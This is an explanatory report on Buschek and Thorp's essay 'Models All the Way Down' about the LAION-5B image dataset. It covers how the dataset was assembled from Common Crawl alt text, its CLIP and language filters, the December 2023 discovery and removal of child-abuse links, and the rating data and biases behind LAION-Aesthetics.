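# "Models All the Way Down": Christo Buschek and Jer Thorp's investigation of the LAION-5B dataset

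## The investigation, its authors and the dataset it examines

*Models All the Way Down*, by Christo Buschek and Jer Thorp, is a visual essay about LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web. Developers have used the list to train several image generators, including Stable Diffusion. The essay is a single scrolling web page in five parts, with sample images between short passages of text, and Buschek and Thorp published the data behind it on GitHub. The essay examines how the contents of LAION-5B were selected. Software picked almost all of them, and the title refers to the fact that some of that software had learned from earlier collections of the same kind.

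The essay dates from March 2024. It mentions a discovery made in "December", meaning December 2023. The earliest dated notice of the essay is HOLO's *Christo Buschek and Jer Thorp Deconstruct Troubled Foundational AI Dataset* (2024), from 26 March. Open Future's *Seeing like an algorithm* (2024) followed on 27 March.

Buschek is a programmer and data journalist who shared the 2021 Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting with Megha Rajagopalan and Alison Killing for a BuzzFeed News series on the mass detention of Muslims in China. According to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Megha Rajagopalan, Alison Killing and Christo Buschek of BuzzFeed News*, the three used satellite images, architectural analysis and interviews with two dozen former prisoners. Thorp is an artist and writer who works with data. According to the Library of Congress, in 2009 he designed the algorithm that placed nearly 3,000 names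 on the 9/11 Memorial in Manhattan, and he later held residencies at the New York Times and the Library.

Buschek and Thorp made the essay for Knowing Machines, a research project on how people train machine-learning systems and on the datasets they use. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California who wrote *Atlas of AI*, leads the project, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funds it. The Engelberg Center on Innovation Law and Policy at New York University's law school lists the project as one of its own, and Buschek held a fellowship at the center. The Knowing Machines team has also built a tool for browsing training sets and interviewed 18 people who create them.

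The programme of Dataharvest, a conference for investigative journalists, describes Buschek's 2024 talk there as the product of a collaboration between Knowing Machines, the German weekly Der Spiegel and the investigative newsroom Paper Trail Media. Der Spiegel's article is listed by the Information is Beautiful Awards as *How the worldview of artificial intelligence is created by Der SPIEGEL*, with Buschek credited as data analyst. In the article's breakdown of LAION-5B's sources by type, 15 percent of the material came from art and entertainment sites and 13 percent from online shops.

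### What LAION-5B holds

A training set is the collection of examples from which a model learns, which for an image generator are pictures with captions. The training software processes them in batches, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly after each one so that the model's images for a given caption come closer to the training pictures with similar captions. The model will usually draw a subject badly if it rarely appears in the set. Buschek and Thorp hold that the contents of the training set influence a model more than anything else.

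LAION-5B is a list of records, known as image–text pairs, and contains no image files. Each record gives the web address of an image, a caption taken from the page where the image appeared, the image's height and width, and a score for how well the caption matches the image. It also estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the image is "unsafe" (mainly, pornographic) and the chance that it has a watermark. Anyone who wants to train a model has to download the images from their addresses, but Beaumont (2022), in *LAION-5B*, the post that announced the dataset, reported that ten computers had downloaded them all in a week. LAION released the list under a permissive licence, while the images stay under whatever copyright they already had.

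"Models All the Way Down" refers to images "in" LAION-5B, as nearly everyone does, though the dataset is a list of links to images. This shorthand causes problems only when someone wants an image removed, because deleting the link leaves the image on the web and in every copy that a laboratory has already downloaded.

The addresses came from Common Crawl, a small non-profit that has archived the public web since 2008. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) puts the archive at more than 9.5 petabytes and ranks it among the most important sources of training data for generative AI. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, the academic paper on the dataset, explain that Common Crawl publishes a snapshot roughly every month and that each recent one covers around 3 billion web pages. (Buschek and Thorp write "websites", which is a slip; a single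 website can have millions of pages.)

The captions are alt text, words that a programmer can include in a web page's code to stand in for an image. Screen readers read alt text aloud to blind visitors, and search engines can use it to index the page without analysing the image. In one of the essay's examples, a photograph from a plant nursery has the alt text "Garden center worker selling potted flower". LAION used billions of these lines as free, ready-made descriptions.

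Many of the captions don't describe their pictures, so LAION filtered the pairs using CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP converts a picture or a piece of text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image–text pairs so that a picture's embedding would be similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other pictures' captions. The similarity between two embeddings is therefore a rough measure of whether the text fits the picture. LAION kept only the pairs whose embeddings were similar enough, about one in ten of those it collected.

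### Why LAION built it, and what it advised

LAION stands for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network. *LAION Roars*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, helped found it and that volunteers assembled the dataset for roughly $10,000. The models that had impressed people since 2021 depended on hundreds of millions or billions of image–text pairs, and the volunteers objected that the companies that owned those collections kept them private. The collection used to train a model called BASIC had 6.6 billion pairs, while MS-COCO, a public dataset with human-written labels, had 330,000. Schuhmann and his colleagues believed that research had become concentrated in a handful of industrial laboratories, and that outsiders could neither repeat the results nor inspect the data.

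Buschek and Thorp describe LAION's purpose differently, as basic research into dataset curation, and specifically as an attempt to build a training set with no humans involved. That aim is much less prominent in LAION's own documents. Beaumont names handling uncurated web data as one motive, and Schuhmann and colleagues say they tagged offensive images instead of deleting them partly to encourage research on curation, but both put open access to large-scale training first. Automation seems more like the only feasible method for a volunteer group at this scale than the subject of its research.

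In the announcement, Beaumont called the dataset uncurated, said that its links might lead to disturbing content, and added, "we however do not recommend using it for creating ready-to-go industrial products". Beaumont's reason was that basic research on the safety of such large models was still in progress. The paper is firmer, recommending academic research only and advising against any deployed system whose makers have not carefully investigated the model's behaviour and biases.

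Buschek and Thorp say that this warning has largely gone unheeded, and name Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, two popular image generators, as models trained in part on LAION-5B. The paper confirms this for Stable Diffusion, listing three subsets used in its training. But saying the warning was ignored understates LAION's own role, because LAION warned against products while presenting as a success a model that anyone could download and build one on. Beaumont thanks Stability, the company behind Stable Diffusion, for computing resources in the announcement, and Schuhmann and colleagues present Stable Diffusion as evidence that their dataset works.

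### The Stanford finding and the withdrawal

The essay opens with a case that had been in the news three months earlier. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the abuse of online services, reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) relied mainly on hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from files. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of abuse images they have already identified, so a program can recognise a known image without anyone looking at it. Thiel used exact hashes together with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool whose hashes still match after small changes to a picture. He also searched for pictures whose embeddings lay close to others and ran automatic classifiers to find new candidates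 for outside bodies to verify. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed none of the abuse content. They reported their matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

The published counts differ slightly. Thiel refers in the abstract to "many hundreds" of known instances plus the newly verified ones. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported over 1,000 images, as does the essay. In its post announcing the cleaned dataset, LAION (2024) gave the number as 1,008 links to "CSAM" or "likely CSAM".

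LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. It had learned of the report from Bloomberg, and later complained that Stanford had known of the links for weeks or months and had told the press first. Computer security researchers who find a dangerous flaw usually warn the responsible party before the public. LAION argued that the late notice had left the links in circulation for longer than necessary.

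When Buschek and Thorp published, LAION-5B was still offline. Five months later, on 30 August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. LAION had obtained about 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, and a further 3,114 from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of the LAION-5B images computed in early 2023, so its staff never had to open a suspect link. Thiel's list produced 1,714 matches, the Canadian list 1,129 and the British list 18. Because many links were on more than one list, the total was 2,236, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION estimates that most of the other 1,228 were dead by then. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children.

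The figure of 2,236 links is an upper bound only on known material as of July 2024, because hash lists can't match a picture that the organisations haven't catalogued. LAION calls it a strict upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands of such links.

According to LAION, most of the matched images had scored above 0.95 on its own "unsafe" estimate, and the great majority above 0.99. These scores had been in the metadata since 2022, but they were of little use on their own because at least 65 million other pairs also scored above 0.95, and the estimate could not distinguish illegal images from legal pornography. LAION had run a separate filter for illegal content before release, and the links to these images had passed it.

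LAION therefore removed many more pairs than the 2,236 for the re-release. The research version drops every pair that scores above 0.95 and also matches a filter of suspicious keywords, about 65 million pairs. The "research-safe" version lowers the threshold to 0.45 to remove most pornography and drops about 176 million. LAION gives the size of Re-LAION-5B as 5,526,641,167 pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion. That difference is larger than either cut.

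LAION has continued to publish lists of web addresses collected from Common Crawl. In 2026, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues released a list of 1.3 billion video addresses in *LAION Big Video Dataset*.

### Studying what nobody can look through

Buschek and Thorp found the Stanford discovery alarming but not surprising, since no one had ever looked through the dataset and no one could. They calculate that a person viewing one image per second, eight hours a day, five days a week, with no holidays, would need a little over 781 years to see all 5.85 billion images.

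The calculation is correct, but it assumes one viewer. A large company might consider employing 781 people to finish in a year, though a volunteer group with $10,000 could not. Some questions also don't require viewing every pair. A random sample of a few thousand would give a good enough estimate of the share that are advertisements, and LAION tested its own "unsafe" classifier on 3,000 hand-labelled images. Sampling fails for rare content. The 1,008 bad links among 5.85 billion pairs amount to one in every 5.8 million, so the single viewer would see one about every nine months.

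Hash matching can find rare images that somebody has already identified, but it can't show which websites supplied the pictures, whose languages and tastes they reflect, or why one picture is in the set and a similar one is not. To answer those questions, Buschek and Thorp follow LAION's procedure stage by stage. At each stage they ask what the software measured and where LAION set the cutoff, then count what fell on either side or look at the image-text pairs that scored highest. They can do this because LAION published its list, scores and code. OpenAI has never released the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP, the model LAION used to select its pairs, so nobody outside the company can examine CLIP's training data in the same way.

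## From web pages to image–text pairs: alt text, language detection and the CLIP threshold

LAION's software read Common Crawl's metadata files instead of whole web pages. These files are smaller and list each page's links and image tags. An image tag is the code that gives a browser the address of a picture, and it can also contain alt text. A program can get through this metadata much faster than through complete pages, according to *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021), the post that announced LAION-5B's smaller predecessor, LAION-400M. The software took every image tag that had alt text and ignored the rest.

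Common Crawl had already left out parts of the web. According to the Mozilla Foundation, its crawler prioritises domains that many other sites link to, so it is less likely to reach the sites of marginalised communities. Facebook and the New York Times, among others, block the crawler from most or all of their pages.

LAION next ran each caption through CLD3, a language detector from Google, and sorted the pairs into three groups: English, another language, and no clear language. It then downloaded the images, using what Schuhmann and colleagues describe as roughly 300 small rented machines, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion images would take four to six months, which fits the dates in the paper's datasheet, September 2021 to January 2022.

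The software discarded any pair whose caption had fewer than five characters or whose image file was smaller than 5 KB, as well as images so large they could have crashed it. It also removed duplicates, but only by comparing web addresses, so a picture posted at two addresses could enter the dataset twice. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an audit of hateful captions in LAION's datasets, cites an estimate that nearly 30 percent of the English pairs, about 700 million, are duplicates.

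The last main step used CLIP to compare the captions with the pictures for the first time, and cut more than 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion.

### Why websites write alt text

Buschek and Thorp counted the pairs by website. Nearly 155 million come from the picture-sharing site Pinterest, 140 million from Shopify, which hosts online shops, and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing PowerPoint presentations. All three host many images and have a reason to attach alt text to them. SlidePlayer seems to fill it in automatically with the words on each slide. Pinterest generates its captions from alt text, so its users learned to write it before pinning a picture. Shopify's merchants word theirs to rank high in Google's results.

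According to the essay, fewer than 40 percent of images on the web have alt text, so a site that supplies it for nearly every image contributes a disproportionate share of images. But *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), an audit of CLIP filtering in a similar dataset, cites a survey that found only 22.1 percent of images on the home pages of the million most popular websites lacked alt text. Those pages probably get more care than the rest of the web, yet even there, 10.9 percent of the images with alt text had something useless, such as the word "blank".

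Buschek and Thorp conclude that LAION-5B reflects how search engines represent the world more than how humans see it, and that commercial logic shaped the dataset. One of their examples is a picture with the alt text "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", which names a product and a shop rather than describing the picture as a person might to a friend.

LAION had conceded much of this in 2022. Schuhmann and colleagues list alt text among the dataset's technical limitations, and warn that it may be spam for search engines or "an incoherent list of keywords". As a reason to worry less, they cite BASIC, a model trained on 6.6 billion private image–text pairs. Its makers turned 5 billion of the captions into lists of category names, and the model still got strong results at classifying images. Keywords may therefore be enough to teach a model to recognise a handbag, but this doesn't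 show that they are enough to teach it how people describe a scene.

The essay's conclusion is better supported on commerce than on search engines. Of the three sites, only Shopify has captions that people write mainly for Google. The three sites supply only about 6 percent of the dataset, whose images come from millions of domains. Der Spiegel's breakdown put online shops at 13 percent of the material. Commerce has a large presence in LAION-5B, but these counts don't show that it accounts for most of the captions.

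### The similarity score

A picture's embedding and its caption's contain equally many numbers, several hundred each, so one can think of them as two arrows in the same space. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. For an image embedding a and a caption embedding b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. |a| is the arrow's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two arrows that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1.

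Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) for the image and (−3, 4) for the caption. The products add up to 3 × (−3) + 4 × 4 = 7. Drawn as arrows, both embeddings have length 5, so the score is 7 / (5 × 5) = 0.28. This is LAION's threshold for English pairs, and it corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees between the arrows. A caption at (−4, 3) would score 0, and LAION would have dropped the pair.

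CLIP rarely produces high scores even for good captions, so a threshold of 0.28 is stricter than it looks on a scale that runs up to 1. *Moonworks Lunara Aesthetic Dataset* (2026) presents a collection whose captions consistently fit their images, and reports an average score of 0.317 with the same version of CLIP (ViT-B/32). Buschek and Thorp found only 22,645 pairs in all of LAION-5B that scored above 0.5, or about one in 258,000.

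They then looked at pairs that scored above 0.46. Most were pictures of text whose alt text repeated the same words. This helps explain why SlidePlayer is so prominent, since its alt text copies what is on the slide. It may also explain the "overwhelming number" of screenshots that Birhane and colleagues noticed when they looked through LAION's data by hand, though they lacked the resources to measure the share.

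For captions in other languages, and for those with no clear language, LAION used a multilingual version of CLIP and a lower threshold, 0.26. Different models give different ranges of scores, so we can't tell from the thresholds alone whether LAION filtered English captions more strictly than the rest. Hong and colleagues report that keeping the top 30 percent of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl, requires a threshold of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 but 0.243 with a larger version of CLIP.

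Many scores fall close to the threshold. Buschek and Thorp calculate that raising it by just 0.01 would have removed 937,489,831 pairs, 16 percent of the dataset. They add that an equally small shift the other way could have let in hundreds of millions more. This second claim is a guess, because LAION did not keep the raw data and nobody can count the pairs that just missed. It is a good guess, because about nine in ten candidates scored too low and, among those that passed, scores nearer the threshold are more common. There were therefore probably at least as many pairs just below the threshold as just above it. Researchers could check this roughly with CommonPool, which was published before any CLIP filtering.

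### How LAION chose the threshold

According to the essay, LAION chose its threshold by training a model on samples from Common Crawl and comparing it against benchmarks such as ImageNet-1K, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. But Beaumont wrote in LAION's 2022 announcement that the thresholds "were selected based on human inspection of the test results". Schuhmann had explained the year before that, for LAION-400M, the volunteers tried several values, had people judge how well the texts fitted the images, and settled on 0.3 as the conservative choice, although 0.28 and 0.29 "also seemed okay in many cases". *LAION-400M* (2021), the paper on that dataset, also attributes the choice to human inspection.

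The mix-up is understandable, because LAION did train models on its data and test them on ImageNet. But Schuhmann and colleagues present those experiments as a check on data that LAION had already filtered. Hong and colleagues give a version close to the essay's, in which the makers of LAION-400M, LAION-5B and a later dataset called DataComp all picked thresholds to improve benchmark results. This is accurate for DataComp. In *DataComp* (2023), the researchers filtered the same pool at a range of thresholds, trained models on what was left and compared the scores. Beaumont's phrase "test results" is vague, so what people inspected at LAION may have included benchmark scores, but people still made the decision.

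This correction is significant because a few volunteers chose the cutoff by looking at examples, and it eliminated some 44 billion candidates. The essay describes LAION-5B as a dataset built with no humans involved and treats the benchmark model as one more layer of machinery. The volunteers' judgement is harder to examine than a benchmark would be. For LAION-400M, Schuhmann at least reports a check of 3,456 pairs that found three bad captions, though he doesn't define "bad". Beaumont gives no such figure for the 0.28 threshold, and the announcement doesn't explain how the inspectors judged captions in more than 100 languages for the 0.26 threshold.

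In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, an audit of racial bias in models trained on LAION's data, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) object to lowering the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28. They write that the reasoning behind it "is not clear" and suspect that LAION wanted to get past 5 billion pairs. The essay's count makes this more plausible, because without the 937 million pairs closest to the threshold, LAION-5B would have had about 4.9 billion. But Schuhmann had already called 0.28 acceptable in many cases, and had announced plans for datasets of 1 billion pairs, 2 billion "and so on". The volunteers may have accepted slightly looser matches to get a much larger dataset. If so, they should have said so and published examples from above and below 0.28.

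Some evidence suggests that the looser threshold may have let in more hateful text. In their 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues ran a hate-speech classifier over 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. The share flagged as hateful, targeted or aggressive was 0.298 percent in the first sample and 0.344 percent in the second. They suggest that the increase could be due to the looser threshold or to LAION having reached lower-quality parts of Common Crawl, but their data can't separate the two. A simple way to test this would be to repeat the comparison using only the pairs in the larger dataset that score above 0.3.

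Other researchers now use LAION's CLIP thresholds as reference points. *ReSpec* (2025), a paper on filtering video, describes dropping pairs below a CLIP threshold as common practice and tests values including 0.3, 0.28 and 0.26, citing LAION.

### What the score ignores

The contents of an image affected whether LAION kept it. Buschek and Thorp say the contents had no influence, which is wrong if taken literally. CLIP computes the image's embedding from the picture, so replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a bicycle, under the same caption, would change the score and could easily change whether the image was kept. LAION also used CLIP embeddings to look for illegal images.

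The essay is right that the score measures only whether the picture and the caption match. A dull product photograph with an accurate product name passes, while a remarkable photograph will probably fail if its alt text is a file name or tells the story behind the picture without mentioning what is visible. The score doesn't depend on whether the image or the caption is legal, truthful or worth learning from, so an insult can pass if CLIP associates its words with the picture. In a 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues found violent sexual captions attached to inoffensive images, so CLIP could let such text through whatever the picture showed.

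CLIP is also an imperfect measure of how well an image and its text match. LAION used a small version because OpenAI had not released the larger ones when the work began, and Schuhmann and colleagues accept that it probably kept some poorly matched pairs and threw out some good ones. Birhane and colleagues raise a more basic doubt in the 2024 audit, citing a finding by Steck and colleagues that cosine similarity can give arbitrary results for learned embeddings. This objection applies less to CLIP than to many other models, because OpenAI trained CLIP specifically to give true pairs a high cosine similarity and false pairs a low one. A more practical problem is that OpenAI treated the pairs in its training set as the true ones, and it has not disclosed that set.

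### Language labels and the Luxembourgish captions

LAION released the dataset in three parts, one for each group of captions sorted by CLD3. Users can't download LAION-5B as a single file, so they have to choose among the parts.

| Part | Pairs | Share of the total | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.32 billion | 40% | 0.28 |
| Other languages | 2.26 billion | 39% | 0.26 (multilingual CLIP) |
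| No clear language | 1.27 billion | 22% | 0.26 (multilingual CLIP) |

After English, the most common label is Russian, with 241 million captions in Beaumont's count, then French with 168 million and German with 150 million. Buschek and Thorp compared the labels with the number of people who speak each language. English has 1.6 captions per speaker, Dutch 3 and Icelandic 7, while Swahili has one caption for every 35 speakers. They warn that these ratios reflect the language detector's faults more than Common Crawl itself.

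Buschek and Thorp use Luxembourgish to show that CLD3 mislabels captions. It labelled 34,270,773 captions as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, but most of those they sampled were in English or some other language. They don't know why the errors ended up under Luxembourgish. The captions' length and content probably made detection harder, since captions in the multilingual part average 52 characters and many consist largely of names, which look much the same in several languages.

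The essay mistakenly describes this as one caption "for every 114 images". The Luxembourgish label covers about 1 in 171 pairs in the whole dataset, or 1 in 66 in the multilingual part. The figure of 114 seems to be the number of captions per speaker, since dividing the captions by the 300,000 speakers gives that number. The essay's comparison with Common Crawl still holds. Only about 53,500 pages there, or 1 in 58,000, have the Luxembourgish label, so it is about 340 times as common in LAION-5B.

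These errors must also have determined whether some pairs got into the dataset. LAION detected a caption's language before running CLIP, so an English caption mistaken for Luxembourgish went to the multilingual model and had to score at least 0.26. With the right label, it would have gone to the English model and had to score at least 0.28.

Buschek and Thorp also claim that for models trained on LAION-5B, English and English-speaking culture count for more than all the other languages combined. By CLD3's labels this is true, but only by about 60 million pairs, or 1 percent of the dataset. The group with no clear language, at 1.27 billion pairs, is 21 times as large as that margin. Correcting the mistakes the essay found would widen the margin, since some captions labelled Luxembourgish are in English. But nobody has measured how many captions CLD3 wrongly labelled as English, or which languages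 the undetermined captions belong to. It is safer to say that English is by far the largest single language, with nearly ten times as many captions as Russian.

LAION's process also probably did not favour English much beyond its existing share of Common Crawl. By the essay's figure, about 45 percent of Common Crawl is mainly in English. In LAION-5B, English accounts for 40 percent of all pairs, or 51 percent of those with an identified language. An English caption does not necessarily come from an English-speaking country, since a shop in Shenzhen or Milan that sells abroad may write its alt text in English.

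The balance between the three parts hardly matters for Stable Diffusion, the best-known model trained on this data. Its developers used the English part, along with a subset of high-resolution images and LAION-Aesthetics, a subset that LAION selected for visual appeal.

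## How LAION-Aesthetics was selected, and whose taste it records

People who use image generators mostly want attractive pictures, but the CLIP threshold did not select for attractiveness. LAION therefore trained a model to estimate how much people would like an image and ran it on the English part of LAION-5B. Schuhmann (2022) announced the resulting subsets in *LAION-Aesthetics* that August. Buschek and Thorp use them to argue that the tastes of a very small group can have an outsized influence on how AI-generated images look.

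### How the aesthetic predictor works

The aesthetic predictor estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Its input is the image's embedding from ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP than the one LAION used to match captions. The predictor multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ + b

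Here e₁ to eₙ are the numbers in the embedding, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is the constant. During training, software adjusted the weights and the constant until the scores came as close as possible to people's ratings of sample images. After that, they stayed the same for every picture. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, the weights were 2 and 3, and the constant was 2. The score would be (2 × 0.6) + (3 × 0.8) + 2 = 5.6, which passes a threshold of 5 but not 6.

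*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the predictor and traces how LAION made it. The model it describes has several layers, but they are linear, so together they compute a single weighted sum. A feature of the embedding that adds half a point to a landscape's score also adds half a point to an abstract print's, so the model can do little to apply different standards to different kinds of picture.

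LAION had built an earlier version from only 4,000 or 5,000 rated images (its two accounts give different numbers). After looking at samples, LAION judged everything that scored above 5 to be good enough for training image generators. About 43 percent of the English images scored that high. The second version, which produced the subsets in the table, gave only about 25 percent a score of 5 or higher.

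| Minimum score | Image–text pairs | Share of the English part |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.1% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Each subset includes all the smaller ones. Three are smaller than the subset of 600 million pairs that Buschek and Thorp call the smallest, and the smallest of these has about a thousandth as many pairs. The aesthetic scores bunch together much as the CLIP scores did. Raising the threshold from 4.75 to 5 removes 339 million pairs, and raising it from 5 to 6 removes 98 percent of what remains.

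### Where the ratings came from

LAION trained the second version of the predictor on three collections of rated images. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions contains pictures that volunteers generated with early AI models, through a bot on the chat service Discord, and then rated from 1 to 10. John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, released it in 2022. Aesthetic Visual Analysis, or AVA, contains photographs and ratings that computer-vision researchers copied in 2012 from dpchallenge.com, a photography competition site, without asking its members. LAION made the third collection, LAION-Logos, to help the predictor score images that contain lettering.

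| Collection | Images | Share of training images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 60% | 210.1 | Members of dpchallenge.com |
| Simulacra | 146,372 | 34% | 1.2 | 294 Discord users |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 6% | 1.48 | 18 LAION volunteers |

These counts come from Taylor and colleagues. Schuhmann and the essay both put LAION-Logos at 15,000 images, and it is unclear why the counts differ. LAION-Logos is barely documented, and Taylor and colleagues found it only through an unlisted YouTube video that Schuhmann had posted in LAION's Discord.

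Buschek and Thorp also mistakenly describe Simulacra as having 176,000 "top scoring" images, when that figure is the number of ratings. Biderman reports over 238,000 images and over 176,000 ratings in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, and 146,372 rated images with an average of 1.2 ratings each gives nearly the same total. The predictor therefore learned from images people disliked as well as ones they liked.

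### How few people the ratings represent

Buschek and Thorp's evidence on Simulacra comes from its makers, who acknowledge that a "handful of users" submitted most of the ratings. The makers describe these users as largely Western and educated developers of AI art, with "nerdy" and "esoteric" tastes. Taylor and colleagues found that the 50 most active raters gave 87.4 percent of the ratings.

For AVA, the essay relies on dpchallenge.com's leaderboard of reviewers. The top 50 had given more than 7.5 million reviews, and 95 percent of the 41 who listed a location were in the United States, Canada or Europe. Most seemed to be middle-aged hobbyists from small American cities. The essay traces Midjourney's standard of visual appeal to "a handful of esoteric nerds" and a 65-year-old mechanical engineer in southeastern Wisconsin.

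The engineer is a poor example of whose taste LAION-Aesthetics records. At 210 ratings per photograph, AVA contains about 54 million ratings. The top 50 reviewers have given an average of about 150,000 reviews each, equal to 0.3 percent of that total, so together they could have given at most 14 percent of AVA's ratings. Their real share is probably much lower, because the leaderboard also counts reviews from after 2012. LAION also trained on each photograph's average rating. If 209 people gave a picture an average of 5.5 and the engineer gave it a 10, the average would rise by about 0.02.

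The essay's remark about esoteric nerds is much better supported, because LAION counted each image once, however many people had rated it. Simulacra supplied only about 0.3 percent of the ratings but 34 percent of the training images. One Simulacra rating therefore carried roughly 175 times the weight of one dpchallenge vote. If the 50 busiest Simulacra raters spread their ratings evenly over the images, they determined the target scores for about 30 percent of the training images. The ratings in LAION-Logos were as concentrated, coming from 18 people, but it made up only 6 percent of the training images.

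Schuhmann probably influenced the selection more than any rater did, though the essay doesn't mention this. He tried several models and chose the linear one because its ranking of LAION-5B looked best to him, although some of the others predicted people's ratings slightly more accurately. In the video that Taylor and colleagues found, he also says he included each collection once because of his "subjective taste". That decision gave Simulacra's few raters their weight. He was open about how provisional the work was, admitting that he had lost some of the code and asking volunteers to improve on the model. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

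The three collections also measure different things. Simulacra and LAION-Logos record how much someone liked a picture, while AVA records dpchallenge members' votes on entries to themed contests. AVA's compilers found that contests on unpleasant themes, such as fear, drew lower ratings, so the predictor may have learned to give sombre pictures lower scores regardless of quality. They also found that unconventional photographs tended to divide voters. Averaging hides that disagreement, because a picture that half the voters rate 1 and half rate 10 gets the same 5.5 as one that half rate 5 and half rate 6.

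### Which images score well

Taylor and colleagues tested the predictor on LAION-Aesthetics and on two art collections, mainly by comparing images that scored at least 6.5 with the rest. For LAION-Aesthetics they searched the captions for words that refer to groups of people and computed the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of each word with the top subset:

PMI = log (word's frequency in captions scoring 6.5 or more / word's frequency in all the captions)

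A positive value means that a word is more common in the top subset than expected by chance. "Woman" or "women" had the highest value of any term and appeared in 15,706 of the top captions. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were less common than expected. "Gay" appeared in 102 top captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. References to Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were more common than expected, and references to Jews and Muslims were less common.

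These results are a weak guide to what the pictures show, because the predictor doesn't process captions and alt text often leaves out who is in a picture. The search for "white" found 9,617 captions in the top subset, but it would have counted a white dress or a black-and-white photograph. The top subset may contain many women because photographers who caption their work carefully often take portraits of women, or because the predictor scores a woman's portrait higher than a similar one of a man. Scoring matched portraits of women and men would distinguish between these explanations. The comparison also includes only images that scored at least 4.5, so it misses any effect the predictor had on the lower-scoring half of the English part.

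The audit also found that shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts dominate the 1.2 billion pairs that scored 4.5 or more. Sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Flickr and 500px, are much more prominent in the 6.5 subset. Commercial product pictures, which Buschek and Thorp emphasise in LAION-5B as a whole, are therefore less prominent in the subset that researchers use for high visual quality.

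Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 scored 6.5 or more. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, account for 55 of them. None came from the museum's Egyptian or Islamic collections, or its collection of art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reproduces an "imperial gaze", a judgement of the world's art by white Western taste.

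The museum's categories weaken this conclusion. Greek and Roman art, long central to the Western canon, also had no image above 6.5, and its median score of 4.29 was the lowest of all 19 departments, below Islamic art at 4.56 and Egyptian art at 4.65. European sculpture and decorative arts had one high-scoring image out of 37,709. The predictor clearly gives low scores to photographs of objects, and the lowest-scoring departments hold many objects. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this may be part of the explanation. Comparing only paintings across cultures would be a better test of cultural bias.

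Fifteen of the museum's 19 departments had a median score below 5. If LAION had applied its threshold of 5 to the museum's pictures, it would have dropped more than half of the images from each of those 15 departments.

The evidence on style is stronger, because the other art collection, WikiArt, consists mostly of pictures by modern Western artists. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39 percent of its 81,444 images but 73 percent of those that scored 6.5 or more. Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, had 208 of 214 pictures score that high, while Pablo Picasso had 1 of 762 and Salvador Dalí had none of 479. None of 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher.

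Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor comes closer to measuring photorealism, and that AVA's photographs may be the reason. But Impressionist paintings had a slightly higher median score than Realist ones, and Japanese woodblock prints don't look like photographs. A preference for recognisable, scenic subjects fits the results better. Retraining the predictor without AVA's photographs would show how much of this preference comes from them.

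Other researchers have tried to separate subject matter from visual appeal. CVC's *What makes an image beautiful* (2026) presents a dataset of images with as little recognisable content as possible, on the grounds that most datasets in the field carry cultural meanings that affect how people judge beauty. Taylor and colleagues would rather drop the single score and have developers name the quality they want, such as photorealism or a particular visual tradition.

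### Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and later uses

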